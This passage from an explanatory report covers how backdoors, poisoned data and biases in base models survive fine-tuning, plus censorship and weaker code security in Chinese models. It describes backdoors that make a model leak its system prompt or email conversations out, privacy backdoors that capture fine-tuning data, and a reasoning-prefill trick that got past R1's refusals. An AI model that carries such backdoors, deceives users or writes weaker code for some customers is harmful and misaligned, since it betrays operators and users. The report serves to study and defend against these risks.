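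They then planted a backdoor with a blue mug as the trigger and fine-tuned the whole model on clean data. When they restricted the backdoor to the stable parts, a method they call INFUSE, it scored 95.3 per cent after fine-tuning. It scored 42.2 per cent when they spread it over the whole model and 10.8 per cent when they put it in the parts that change most. This is some of the clearest evidence that a backdoor's location affects how well it survives fine-tuning, because the base model and the later tasks were the same in all three cases.

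INFUSE scored 95.3 per cent on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. It scored 91.7 per cent in a second simulator with a different model, and 79.8 per cent on a real robot arm. An earlier attack, BadVLA, scored between 31.7 and 39.4 per cent in the same three settings.

These percentages are not shares of attempts in which the robot did what an attacker wanted. Zhou and colleagues multiply two quantities, the fraction of normal task success that disappears when the trigger is present and the fraction that remains when it is absent. In the real-world test of knocking over an object, the clean robot succeeded in 45 per cent of trials with the mug in view and 46 per cent without it. The backdoored robot succeeded in 8 and 44 per cent. The score is therefore

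$$\left(1 - \frac{8}{45}\right) \times \frac{44}{46} \approx 0.79$$

Across the three real tasks, the clean robot succeeded only 29.3 per cent of the time, so the backdoor was disrupting a model that already failed most attempts. The measure captures sabotage, but not whether an attacker could steer the arm towards a particular harmful movement.

The trigger can also be the length of the input rather than an object or a word, as in *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026). A language model has to track the order of its tokens, which gives it information about the text's length. The researchers trained a model to reveal its system prompt, the operator's private standing instructions, once the input reached 64 tokens. In every trial with 67 or more tokens, the model revealed realistic prompts it had never seen before.

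This backdoor was planted using programming examples, and the model was then fine-tuned to sort news articles by topic. The leak still occurred in about 40 per cent of cases. The model sorted news with 91.55 per cent accuracy, compared with 91.68 per cent for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the backdoor.

A backdoor triggered by conversation length can activate without any action by the attacker, because conversations naturally grow. In a separate test without later fine-tuning, a model had learned to email the conversation to an outside address once it became long enough. The model produced a correct command to do so in 1 per cent of trials below 500 tokens and 75 per cent of trials at 700 tokens or more. The conversation would leak only if the surrounding software carried out the command.

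### Task, layers and length of training

Similarity between the builder's task and the attacker's can either help a backdoor survive fine-tuning or help remove it. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B on clean film reviews removed BadNet but left P-Trojan intact, though both backdoors targeted film reviews. The length-triggered leak lost more than half its strength after training on an unrelated task, and P-Trojan lost a third of its strength when the builder stopped training on the original task. A builder therefore can't assume that either a similar or a dissimilar task is safer.

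The choice of which layers to fine-tune has a more predictable effect. Freezing the layers that contain the backdoor preserves it, as the latent backdoors in face recognition show most clearly. Training those layers may remove the backdoor, but does not always do so. Backdoors survived in Kurita and colleagues' experiments even though every weight was free to change, and in the robot models the stable parts barely changed even though they were not frozen.

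There is less evidence on the length of training. Kurita and colleagues trained for three passes through the data and found that a larger step size helped. The number of steps is only a rough guide, because a long run with tiny steps may move the weights less than a short one with large steps. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, a second round of training reduced BadNet-CE from 77 to 29 per cent in Llama but raised it from 4 to 17 per cent in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so a backdoor that appears nearly gone can evidently recover a little.

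### Poisoned pretraining data

In most of the experiments above, the attacker had the finished weights and could prepare them for the builder's fine-tuning. An attacker without that access could publish doctored documents and wait for an upstream developer to collect them from the web. The developer could then release a backdoored checkpoint without knowing it.

Earlier work assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters instead. The researchers pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and about 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect at every size. If each document were 1,000 tokens long, the poison would make up about 0.004 per cent of the smallest dataset and 0.0001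 per cent of the largest. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

The 250-document figure measures how easily a backdoor gets into a model, but not how long it stays there. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested persistence by pretraining models with up to 7 billion weights, then giving them the usual training that turns a raw model into an assistant. With 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data poisoned, three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. That is a much lower bar than the near-perfect success rates attackers achieve when they prepare the weights themselves.

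### Base models that record the builder's data

A tampered base model can also expose the builder's private fine-tuning data. In the linear model from the previous section, one training step on the example (1, 2, 0) changed the weights by about (−0.095, −0.191, 0), which is the example multiplied by −0.095. Anyone with the weights from before and after that step can subtract one set from the other to find the example's proportions.

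Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, altered pretrained models so that certain weights capture a single example during fine-tuning and then stop changing. In normal training, thousands of updates overlap and blur one another, but here later updates can't overwrite the captured example. An attacker can then reconstruct it from the fine-tuned weights, but only if whoever fine-tuned the model shares them, as many do on public hubs.

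*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor that lets the upstream developer extract fine-tuning prompts with access only to the finished model's answers. The developer trains the base model to repeat its training prompts when it receives a particular instruction, and the model then also repeats prompts that the builder adds during fine-tuning. If a company fine-tunes on customer messages, its product could reveal them. Good accuracy on the company's own task does not rule out the backdoor.

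### Laboratory results and real models

Researchers planted every backdoor described in this section themselves, and none of these studies reports finding a weight backdoor in a model already in use. Wen and colleagues say they tested no deployed commercial system. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who work on detecting backdoors, consider much of the data-poisoning literature out of step with realistic threats in their post *can we find whether models have been backdoored*.

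How well P-Trojan or BAD-BOOM would survive in larger models with longer training is also unknown. The language models that Cui and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues tested had fewer than 2 billion weights, and the builder's training was brief. Kimi K2.5 has more than a trillion weights, and Cursor gave it a long phase of continued pretraining before selling the result.

The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because attackers design backdoors to have no noticeable effect in ordinary use, and scanners for weights are still unreliable. Users may not notice a swapped file either. In 2017, Gu and colleagues checked the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular collection of pretrained networks, and found one model whose file did not match its published checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents. The cause was probably an innocent update, but none of the 24 comments on the model's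 page mentioned the mismatch.

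## Social biases and spurious cues that carry over

A base model can also have faults that nobody planted. Its training data may reflect prejudices about groups of people, or contain a spurious cue, which is a feature that correlates in the data with the right answer but has no bearing on it. Researchers call it bias transfer when the resulting bias persists after a builder adapts the model to a new task. They have found bias transfer in image models even after full fine-tuning, and disagree mainly about how easily a builder can correct it. For language models, they also disagree about how much of a product's bias comes from the base model.

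### Dogs, faces and chain-link fences

Salman and colleagues' yellow square was artificial, so they repeated the test with things that really appear in photographs. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on about 1,000 pictures of each from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Every dog picture also contained a person, but no cat picture did. They then fine-tuned the network on 485 new pictures of each animal, all without people.

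The fine-tuned network's answers still depended heavily on whether a person was in the picture, both when the researchers trained only the last layer and when they trained all the weights. This fits the argument from the linear model, since no person appeared in the new pictures.

In another experiment, Salman and colleagues used a cue that did appear in the target data. From CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, they chose 10,000 pictures in which 80 per cent of the old faces were men and 80 per cent of the young faces were women. They trained a network to sort these by age, then fine-tuned it on 10,000 other faces, half old and half young. They used three versions of the fine-tuning set, in which each age group was all women, 80 per cent women, or half women. In every version, and under both kinds of training, the network relied more on gender than one whose base model was trained on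 a balanced set.

Full fine-tuning on balanced data had removed the influence of the yellow square, but it did not remove the influence of gender, possibly because a network can ignore a square without losing accuracy, while some facial features that indicate gender may also help it predict age.

In both experiments the researchers had exaggerated the bias in the source data, but they also tested an ordinary ImageNet model. Pasting a yellow circle onto its input pictures pushed its predictions towards "tennis ball", and a chain-like pattern pushed them towards "chainlink fence". They fine-tuned the model on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, which has no class for either object. Adding either pattern to the test pictures heavily skewed the fine-tuned model's predictions, while the predictions of a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 remained spread almost evenly over the ten classes.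 The chain pattern had a similar effect on models fine-tuned to recognise birds, flowers and food.

The comparison with networks trained from scratch shows that the sensitivity came from ImageNet. But the researchers pasted the pattern onto every test picture, so the result doesn't measure how many errors the cue would cause in ordinary use.

### Correcting a bias with the fine-tuning data

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) also found that models inherit bias, but they were more optimistic about correcting it. They trained one base model to recognise gender in CelebA and three comparison models to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each model on 1,024 pictures to detect one of 11 other attributes. They measured bias as the gap between women and men in the false positive rate, which is the share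 of faces without the attribute that the model labels as having it.

The gender model led to more bias than the comparison models for only four of the 11 attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags). Bias was more likely to carry over if the attribute was strongly associated with gender in the fine-tuning data, or was harder for a network to learn than gender. The extra bias disappeared with more fine-tuning data, at about 512 pictures for earrings and 4,096 for eyebags. Networks trained from scratch were less biased, but with so few pictures they were also much less accurate.

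Wang and Russakovsky then tried changing the fine-tuning data. In their eyebags task, women made up 20 per cent of the faces with eyebags. When they fine-tuned MoCo, a public image model, on 1,024 pictures with this proportion, its false positive rate was 46 points higher for men than for women. Its performance, measured by AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random face with eyebags above a random face without them), was 0.88.

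Raising women's share of the faces with eyebags from 20 to 30 per cent reduced the gap to 27 points and left the AUC at 0.88. At 40 per cent, the gap was 5 points and the AUC was 0.85. A builder who can't collect more pictures can give the existing ones different weights in training, but this worked less well. It reduced the gap from 45 to 34 points at 30 per cent and to 17 points at 40 per cent, with a similar loss of AUC.

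The same approach helps when a base model has seen too little of something. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned models on 128 pictures of household objects, 10 per cent of them from Dollar Street, a geographically diverse collection. A model pretrained on ImageNet then recognised 8.4 per cent of the objects in Dollar Street, compared with 13.1 per cent for one pretrained on a more diverse collection. Raising the Dollar Street share to 20 per cent, about 13 more pictures, brought the ImageNet model to 21.7 per cent. Accuracy was low throughout, but adding those pictures improved it more than switching to the more diverse base model did.

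Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues were more pessimistic because they froze layers. But the biases from MS-COCO, CelebA and ImageNet all persisted when Salman and colleagues trained every weight, so freezing layers can't be the whole explanation.

The two studies also measured different things. Salman and colleagues compared each model with one from a cleaner base, so they could detect even a small inherited bias. The other study measured the model's entire bias, a 46-point gap in the eyebags task, and much of that gap probably came from fine-tuning data in which 80 per cent of the faces with eyebags were men. Changing those data can reduce the gap even if some inherited bias remains.

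A builder cares most about the total, so Wang and Russakovsky's method is useful in practice. But the builder must know which cue to correct, as with the yellow square, and must also have labels for it. Someone training a flower classifier, for example, is unlikely to think of adding pictures of flowers behind chain-link fences.

### Hospital signatures and patient groups

In medical imaging, one spurious cue is the hospital where a microscope image was made. Hospitals stain tissue samples differently and use different scanners, which leaves traces in the image. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten public base models for such images and found that all of them strongly encode the hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the hospital can be predicted from the internal features of all but one of the models with 93 to 99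 per cent accuracy.

This affects the classifiers that builders train on top of the base models. When these classifiers got the type of cancer wrong, the errors were traceable to images of other types from the same hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also describes a later comparison of 20 models, none of them fully robust. Standardising the stain colours and correcting the features for differences between hospitals did not eliminate the loss of accuracy. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) instead tries retraining ten of the base models.

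Biases against groups of patients are harder to trace to the base model. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) studied a proprietary chest X-ray model. Builders can use it only through an interface that returns its internal features, on which they train a classifier. The researchers trained three such classifiers and scored them by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Compared with the average over all groups, the classifiers scored 6.8 to 7.8 per cent lower for female patients at recognising X-rays with no finding, and 10.7 to 11.6 per cent lower for Black patients at detecting fluid around the lungs.

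A conventional network trained on the same X-rays had smaller disparities, but its developers could adjust all its weights, so the comparison doesn't separate bias in the base model from the effect of freezing it.

Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, found that builders can't predict gaps in performance between groups by checking the base model for information about race. They froze the base model Rad-DINO and trained several kinds of classifier on its features. The early layers contained the least information about race, yet classifiers that used them had the largest gaps. Using features from layers throughout the model improved accuracy on all eight conditions and made race easier to predict, but it increased the gaps for some conditions and reduced them for others. The study used one dataset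 and one base model.

Fine-tuning can also widen disparities. *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025) compared models before and after full fine-tuning and found that disparities by age and gender generally grew in every model except GLoRIA.

### The dispute over language models

Researchers measure intrinsic bias in the base model itself and extrinsic bias in the task for which someone has adapted it. One intrinsic test compares how strongly a model associates an occupation with "she" and with "he":

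$$\text{intrinsic bias} = \log\frac{p_{\text{she}}}{\pi_{\text{she}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{he}}}{\pi_{\text{he}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{she}}$ is the probability the model gives to a sentence such as "she is a nurse", and $\pi_{\text{she}}$ is the probability with the occupation hidden. Dividing by $\pi$ corrects for one pronoun being more common overall. A matching extrinsic test might measure how often a recruitment tool classifies female and male nurses as nurses.

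The bias transfer hypothesis holds that a pretrained model's intrinsic biases carry over into harmful behaviour on the task it is fine-tuned for. If it is true, removing a bias from the base model helps everyone who fine-tunes it.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) found evidence for this in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They studied three kinds of bias: sensitivity to group names in hate speech detection, sensitivity to African American English in toxicity detection, and gender stereotypes about occupations. They fine-tuned RoBERTa with a method that reduces bias, then replaced its final layer and fine-tuned it again in the ordinary way.

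The table shows their simplest test, in which both rounds used posts from the Gab Hate Corpus, a hate speech dataset. The false positive gaps compare sentences that name particular groups with sentences overall, and lower is better. The last column is the percentage of harmless newspaper sentences naming a group that the model correctly accepted.

| Training | Gap on Gab posts | Gap on template sentences | Harmless news sentences accepted |
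|---|---|---|---|
| One round, no correction | 35.6 | 21.5 | 68.6 |
| Two rounds, no correction | 37.4 | 17.7 | 75.4 |
| Two rounds, correction in the first | 34.3 | 10.0 | 81.4 |
| One round, with correction | 18.7 | 4.8 | 84.1 |

The earlier correction persisted through the second round of training, but it had little effect on the Gab posts themselves. Correcting the bias during the builder's own training worked better on every measure. Jin and colleagues also report that the benefit carries over to different tasks, though less reliably when one base model is corrected for several biases.

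Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, also used RoBERTa but reached a much less favourable conclusion. They fine-tuned it to identify 28 occupations from online biographies and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia. Intrinsic and extrinsic bias were correlated, with coefficients of 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across terms for social groups. But changing the base model had little effect on bias in the task.

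One of their changes subtracted an estimated direction of gender bias from the model's representations of words. This reduced the intrinsic bias, but the fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise male surgeons as female ones. They also fine-tuned a network that started from random weights instead of pretrained ones. Its pattern of bias across occupations correlated at 0.93 with the pretrained model's, so a model could evidently learn the pattern from the biographies alone. For toxic comments the correlation was 0.64, and removing the pretraining reduced the typical bias somewhat, but not the largest biases.

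In a regression, a 10 per cent increase in the share of an occupation's biographies using "she" was associated with a 6.5 per cent rise in the rate of recognising women in that occupation relative to men. A large reduction in intrinsic bias was associated with a change of only 0.5 per cent in that relative rate. Steed and colleagues concluded that the fine-tuning data explained most of the bias.

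Other researchers doubted that intrinsic tests predict much. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable correlation between intrinsic and extrinsic measures across hundreds of trained models. They measured intrinsic bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) extended the comparison to 19 newer language models, with similar results.

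Two studies from Apple then found the opposite for models adapted only by prompting. In *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3 8B and 70B, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. They used 3,160 sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two occupations, along the lines of "The mechanic phoned the receptionist because he was running late". For each occupation, they measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male, first by letting the model continue the text and then by asking a multiple-choice question. Across occupations, the two results had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model.

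Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, extended this to questions about other groups. The correlations were at least 0.98 for age and 0.99 for socioeconomic status, but fell as low as 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality.

Changing the prompt had limited success. Asking the smaller Llama model to promote gender equality reduced its average bias only from 27.8 to 25.8 per cent. Temporarily replacing gendered words with neutral placeholders reduced the model's average bias to 5.7 per cent and the correlation to 0.69, but the correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.95 in the other three models.

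### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is that prompting, unlike fine-tuning, leaves all the weights unchanged, so it would be surprising if the biases vanished. But Sivakumar and colleagues also compared Mistral and Falcon before and after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. The correlations were 0.99 and 0.98, and the average bias fell only from 40.9 to 34.1 per cent in Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 per cent in Falcon. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always overwrite a base model's biases.

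The content of the fine-tuning data may matter more. Steed and colleagues trained on about 400,000 biographies, which directly taught the model how gender and occupation correlate. General instructions probably contain much less about this and so leave more of the earlier pattern in place.

Another result from Steed and colleagues supports this explanation. Removing comments that mention particular groups from the toxicity data reduced bias only in models without pretraining. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, found the same with BERT. Their model classified the single word "gay" as toxic. They suggest that BERT learned this from abusive uses on the web and would apply it even if the word never appeared in the fine-tuning data, like the untouched feature in the linear model. Deleting a word from the fine-tuning data keeps the builder from adding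 bias about it, but also removes any chance of correcting the bias already in the base model.

Model type is a less convincing explanation. RoBERTa and BERT fill in missing words, while Llama, Falcon and Mistral generate text from left to right and are far larger. But according to Sivakumar and colleagues, the study of 19 models also included text generators and still found no consistent relationship after fine-tuning.

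Unreliable measures could hide a real relationship. In standard statistical theory, random error in two measures reduces the correlation between them:

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the measures' reliabilities, meaning how well each agrees with itself when repeated. If both are 0.5, even a perfect relationship appears as a correlation of 0.5. However, in the study of 19 models, the correlations still weren't dependable after attempts to correct for noisy test data and for mismatches between the measures.

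The Apple researchers avoided the mismatch by using the same sentences and the same measure both times. This makes their comparison cleaner, but it also makes a high correlation easier to get, because they asked the same model nearly the same question in two formats. Steed and colleagues, by contrast, compared short template sentences with real biographies.

A high correlation also doesn't measure the size of a bias. In the larger Llama model, the average bias fell from 22.0 per cent in free continuation to 9.9 per cent with a simple prompt, yet the correlation was 0.94. If every occupation's bias halved, the correlation would be exactly 1. A builder's product could therefore be much fairer than these coefficients seem to imply.

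Correlation does not establish that the base model caused the bias. Steed and colleagues attribute their correlations mainly to stereotypes that appear in both the pretraining text and the biographies, and Sivakumar and colleagues explicitly make no causal claim. Testing for a cause requires changing either the base model or the fine-tuning data while keeping the other fixed. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) does this by fine-tuning different base models on each other's instruction data. If a bias comes from pretraining, it should stay with the base model when the instructions change. The paper traces the biases mainly to pretraining, with some influence from fine-tuning. It studied errors of reasoning such as the framing effect, in which irrelevant wording changes a decision, so the result may not hold for social stereotypes.

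Jin and colleagues' result also conflicts less with Steed and colleagues' than the papers' titles suggest. Jin and colleagues retrained the whole model on a task much like the builder's, while Steed and colleagues edited the model's word representations or added noise to them. Steed and colleagues consider the earlier result broadly consistent with theirs because it also relies on fine-tuning to overwrite what the base model learned.

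### What to measure, and where

It is safest to test the finished product for bias, with its final weights, prompt and any filters in place. If the builder plans to ship a compressed copy, the test should use that copy, because compression can change a model's biases. An intrinsic bias score for the base model can suggest what to test, particularly if the builder will only write prompts or train the last layer, but it can't replace testing the product.

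The measure of bias should match the harm the model could cause. If a content filter might wrongly silence people, the builder should compare its false positive rates on harmless comments that mention different groups. If a recruitment tool might overlook qualified women, the builder should compare the share of qualified people it identifies in each group.

An ordinary test set may lack the inputs that reveal an inherited bias, so developers can test the model on pairs of inputs that differ in one detail. A travel company could send its booking assistant the same complaint under different guests' names, and the developer of an image classifier could add or remove a person in the background. This method works only for cues that someone has thought to test.

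To find out where a bias comes from, a builder can fine-tune a second base model on the same data. If the bias largely disappears, it probably came from the first base model. If it remains, the fine-tuning data are the more likely source, though two base models trained on similar web text may have the same bias.

Correcting the fine-tuning data is usually the easiest remedy to try, and the builder should then test for bias again. Balancing the groups may not be enough. When Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of men and women in each occupation, the pattern of bias hardly changed, and the results before and after had a correlation of 0.94. Baksi and colleagues found the same, then searched BERT's vocabulary for words closely related to "he" and "she". Removing the top 75 from the biographies reduced the bias for every occupation.

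These tests need enough examples from each group. If a filter wrongly flags 5 of 50 harmless comments about one group, the measured rate is 10 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 18 per cent. With 2,000 comments, the range narrows to roughly 9 to 11 per cent. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) shows that fixed thresholds produce false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. He recommends statistical tests that account for each group's size and identify groups too small to support any conclusion.

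## Political censorship and uneven code security in reused Chinese models

Chinese rules require generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" (CrowdStrike, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). Chinese developers' models often avoid or slant answers about Tiananmen Square, Taiwan or Xinjiang, and tests suggest that the slant often persists in products built from Chinese weights. CrowdStrike, an American security company, and others also claim, on much weaker evidence, that these models write less secure code for customers Beijing dislikes.

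### Filters and weights

A chatbot may refuse a political question because of its weights or because the company hosting it runs a separate filter. Builders who download the weights don't get the filter. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) gives an example of such a filter. Three DeepSeek models returned the same error message on the same five questions about the finances of Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quoted a speech by Xi Jinping.

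CrowdStrike avoided such filters by directly running the weights of DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model. R1 still refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Sometimes it planned the whole program in its reasoning and then refused in its final answer.

*R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but that three American models did not treat as harmful. In 97.3 per cent of cases, R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China instead of an outright refusal, usually without reasoning first. When the researchers started R1's reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeating this if necessary, it gave full answers to 97.9 per cent of the prompts. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training, censored only 13.4 per cent of them. The gap is somewhat exaggerated because the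 researchers chose prompts that R1 had censored, but censorship in one DeepSeek model is clearly a poor predictor of censorship in another.

Censorship can also depend on the language of the question. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking about as censored in Chinese as the most censored DeepSeek model it had tested, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. In an earlier CAISI evaluation, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models did, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Both evaluations cover the original models, not products built on them.

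### Products built on Chinese models

*Guided Intelligence*, a study by Colville, Yang and colleagues for the China Media Project, a research group, examined Chinese models and models built on them from ten companies. It found official Chinese narratives in models from all ten. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency funded the work.

One of the derived models came from Abeja, a Japanese company that builds on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. When asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, the model presented the allegations alongside the Chinese government's denials. One of its answers included the statements that Alibaba Cloud had developed it and that it was inclined to support Beijing's official position. Abeja is unlikely to have trained the model to give that answer.

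NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users, is built on DeepSeek-V3. When researchers asked about the history of Taiwan "as its own country", it gave a balanced answer, but when they misspelled "its" as "it's", NurAI replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. Part of NurAI's slant may not come from the base model, because DeepSeek's staff helped to build the chatbot and some of its answers cited Indonesian newspapers that have agreements with Chinese state media.

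These tests are qualitative. Colville and colleagues asked each question three times and did not compare the products with similar ones built on American models. The tests show that the slant can persist, but not how often it does.

A company can also build on a Chinese model through distillation, training another model on its answers. DeepSeek made six smaller models this way by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples. These models gave refusals or stock answers to only 0.15 to 0.30 per cent of the 10,030 prompts in *R1dacted*, though this measure could miss subtler slants.

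The American company CTGT reached a similar result by distilling DeepSeek V4 Flash into OpenAI's GPT-OSS. According to cgorlla's *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, CTGT wrote 152 pairs of questions, such as one about the Great Leap Forward and one about the Soviet famine in Ukraine, and had four language models score the answers from 0 to 100. On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's scores differed by 45 points between the Chinese and the non-Chinese question. Each distilled model's difference was within a point of its American base model's.

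Critics replied that this was bound to happen, because CTGT's training examples were about finance and never mentioned sensitive Chinese topics. CTGT was testing whether censorship could pass through unrelated data. Earlier research had found this kind of transfer mainly between models with the same starting weights, and CTGT has not yet tested a Chinese base model. The company sells distilled models, but Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that the ones it ships don't use Chinese models.

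Very few censored answers in the training data can teach a fine-tuned model to censor. *R1dacted* added 30 of R1's answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and fine-tuned a small Qwen2.5 model on them. The resulting model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on mathematics and science tests barely fell. A builder who uses a Chinese model to generate training data therefore has good reason to search that data for political answers.

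### Attempts to train the censorship out

The American search company Perplexity released R1-1776-70B as a "decensored" model. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that the model's 8-bit copy refused to discuss ten groups of topics, while the 16-bit original refused none of them. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the 16-bit model during development but was serving the 8-bit one to customers. If rounding the weights to 8 bits can bring the refusals back, the retraining probably suppressed the behaviour without erasing it.

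Hirundo, a company whose business is removing unwanted behaviour from models, reports a more complete result. In *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, Luria (2026) writes that, on a benchmark Hirundo created, 89.8 per cent of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's answers on sensitive topics were censored or followed the party line before the company treated the model, and 2.8 per cent afterwards.

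A builder can also get more honest answers without changing the weights. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that three large Chinese models scored below 30 per cent for honesty but improved greatly when they continued a text instead of answering in a chat, or when they were shown a few example answers first. None of the methods tested, including fine-tuning on honesty data, removed every false answer.

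### Code for sensitive customers

CrowdStrike tested R1 on 50 programming tasks, each with 121 versions of the system prompt. One version mentioned no customer, and the rest each described a different one, such as "a financial institution based in Tibet". Five attempts at each combination produced 30,250 answers per model. Another language model graded the code. On 85 answers that a person also graded, it was 91 per cent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

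Without any trigger words, 19 per cent of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. Lawfare reports a rate of 16 per cent for one of the Western models in the same test. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, R1's rate was 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, though the absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points.

Each description received 250 answers (50 tasks, five times each), so 27.2 per cent is 68 vulnerable programs. If the 19 per cent also comes from 250 answers, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3 per cent of the time. That would be fairly persuasive for a single comparison, but CrowdStrike made 120, and about six should pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. The company reports significant rises for mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, a pattern that is harder to explain by chance, but its post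 gives an exact rate only for the Tibet example.

gersonkroiz's *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* reports a failed attempt to replicate the result, carried out in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The team tried two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and saw no noticeable difference. They also found none when they used simpler yes-or-no grading, or on 282 samples from a standard security test that uses no language-model judge.

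This is weaker evidence against CrowdStrike's finding than it may seem. With 100 answers per condition, a real rise from 19 to 27 per cent would reach statistical significance only about three times in ten. The team's graders also marked about 85 per cent of the code as vulnerable without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. The researchers warn that they have no security background and that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method.

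Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) tested four Chinese models and one American one. When the models were told that the code was for a US federal agency, the vulnerability score rose by 130 per cent for Qwen3-Coder, 20 per cent for MiniMax M2.5 and 5 per cent for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The score did not change for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen is a defence contractor that promotes its own model testing, and it calls in the report for a ban on Chinese models in government work.

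Only 1,016 of the 3,389 runs received a vulnerability score, mainly because of refusals. That leaves about 200 scored answers per model, spread over as many as 27 descriptions of the customer, and Booz Allen gives no confidence intervals. According to Fox News, Booz Allen used the Chinese models online, so the hosting services may have affected the results.

Hirundo ran a narrower test with a better measure of security. It asked Qwen3-Coder-30B to build the same web service, a store for users' secrets, many times, and attacked each running app with ready-made exploits. The model built 190 apps each for a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group, and 380 for neutral customers such as a football fan site. The US contractor's apps were 19 per cent more likely to be hackable than the Chinese contractor's. Those for the Hong Kong group were 28 per cent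 more likely to let any user read everyone's secrets.

Those percentages are relative, so how strong they are as evidence depends on the underlying rates. If 30 per cent of the Chinese contractor's apps were hackable, about 36 per cent of the American contractor's were, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in four. If the rates were 70 and 83 per cent, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 500.

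Telling the model to follow security best practices did not help. With that instruction, the US contractor's apps were 27 per cent more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's, though Hirundo built only 70 apps for the contractor in this condition.

All the gaps disappeared after Hirundo removed the model's political alignment, which Luria presents as the first proof that the weakness is in the weights. But CrowdStrike had also run the weights directly, so whatever it measured was in them too. A gap that arose by chance would probably have vanished on retesting, regardless of what Hirundo did to the model. A better control would be a copy of Qwen3-Coder with some unrelated behaviour removed.

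### Planting, side effect or noise

None of these tests provides evidence that a developer planted the weakness on purpose. CrowdStrike considers deliberate planting unlikely, and Booz Allen says it has no proof of intent. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, told Fox News that Booz Allen's study seemed credible but that deliberate planting was "pretty implausible". Backdoors that researchers plant often work almost every time, whereas the Tibet prompt added eight percentage points to a rate of 19 per cent. The small effect does not rule out sabotage, because a saboteur might prefer a weak effect that is easy to deny.

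CrowdStrike suggests that R1's worse code is a side effect of political training. Researchers have found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly elsewhere, an effect called emergent misalignment. R1 may have learned to associate Falun Gong with something negative, and may therefore write worse code whenever the name appears.

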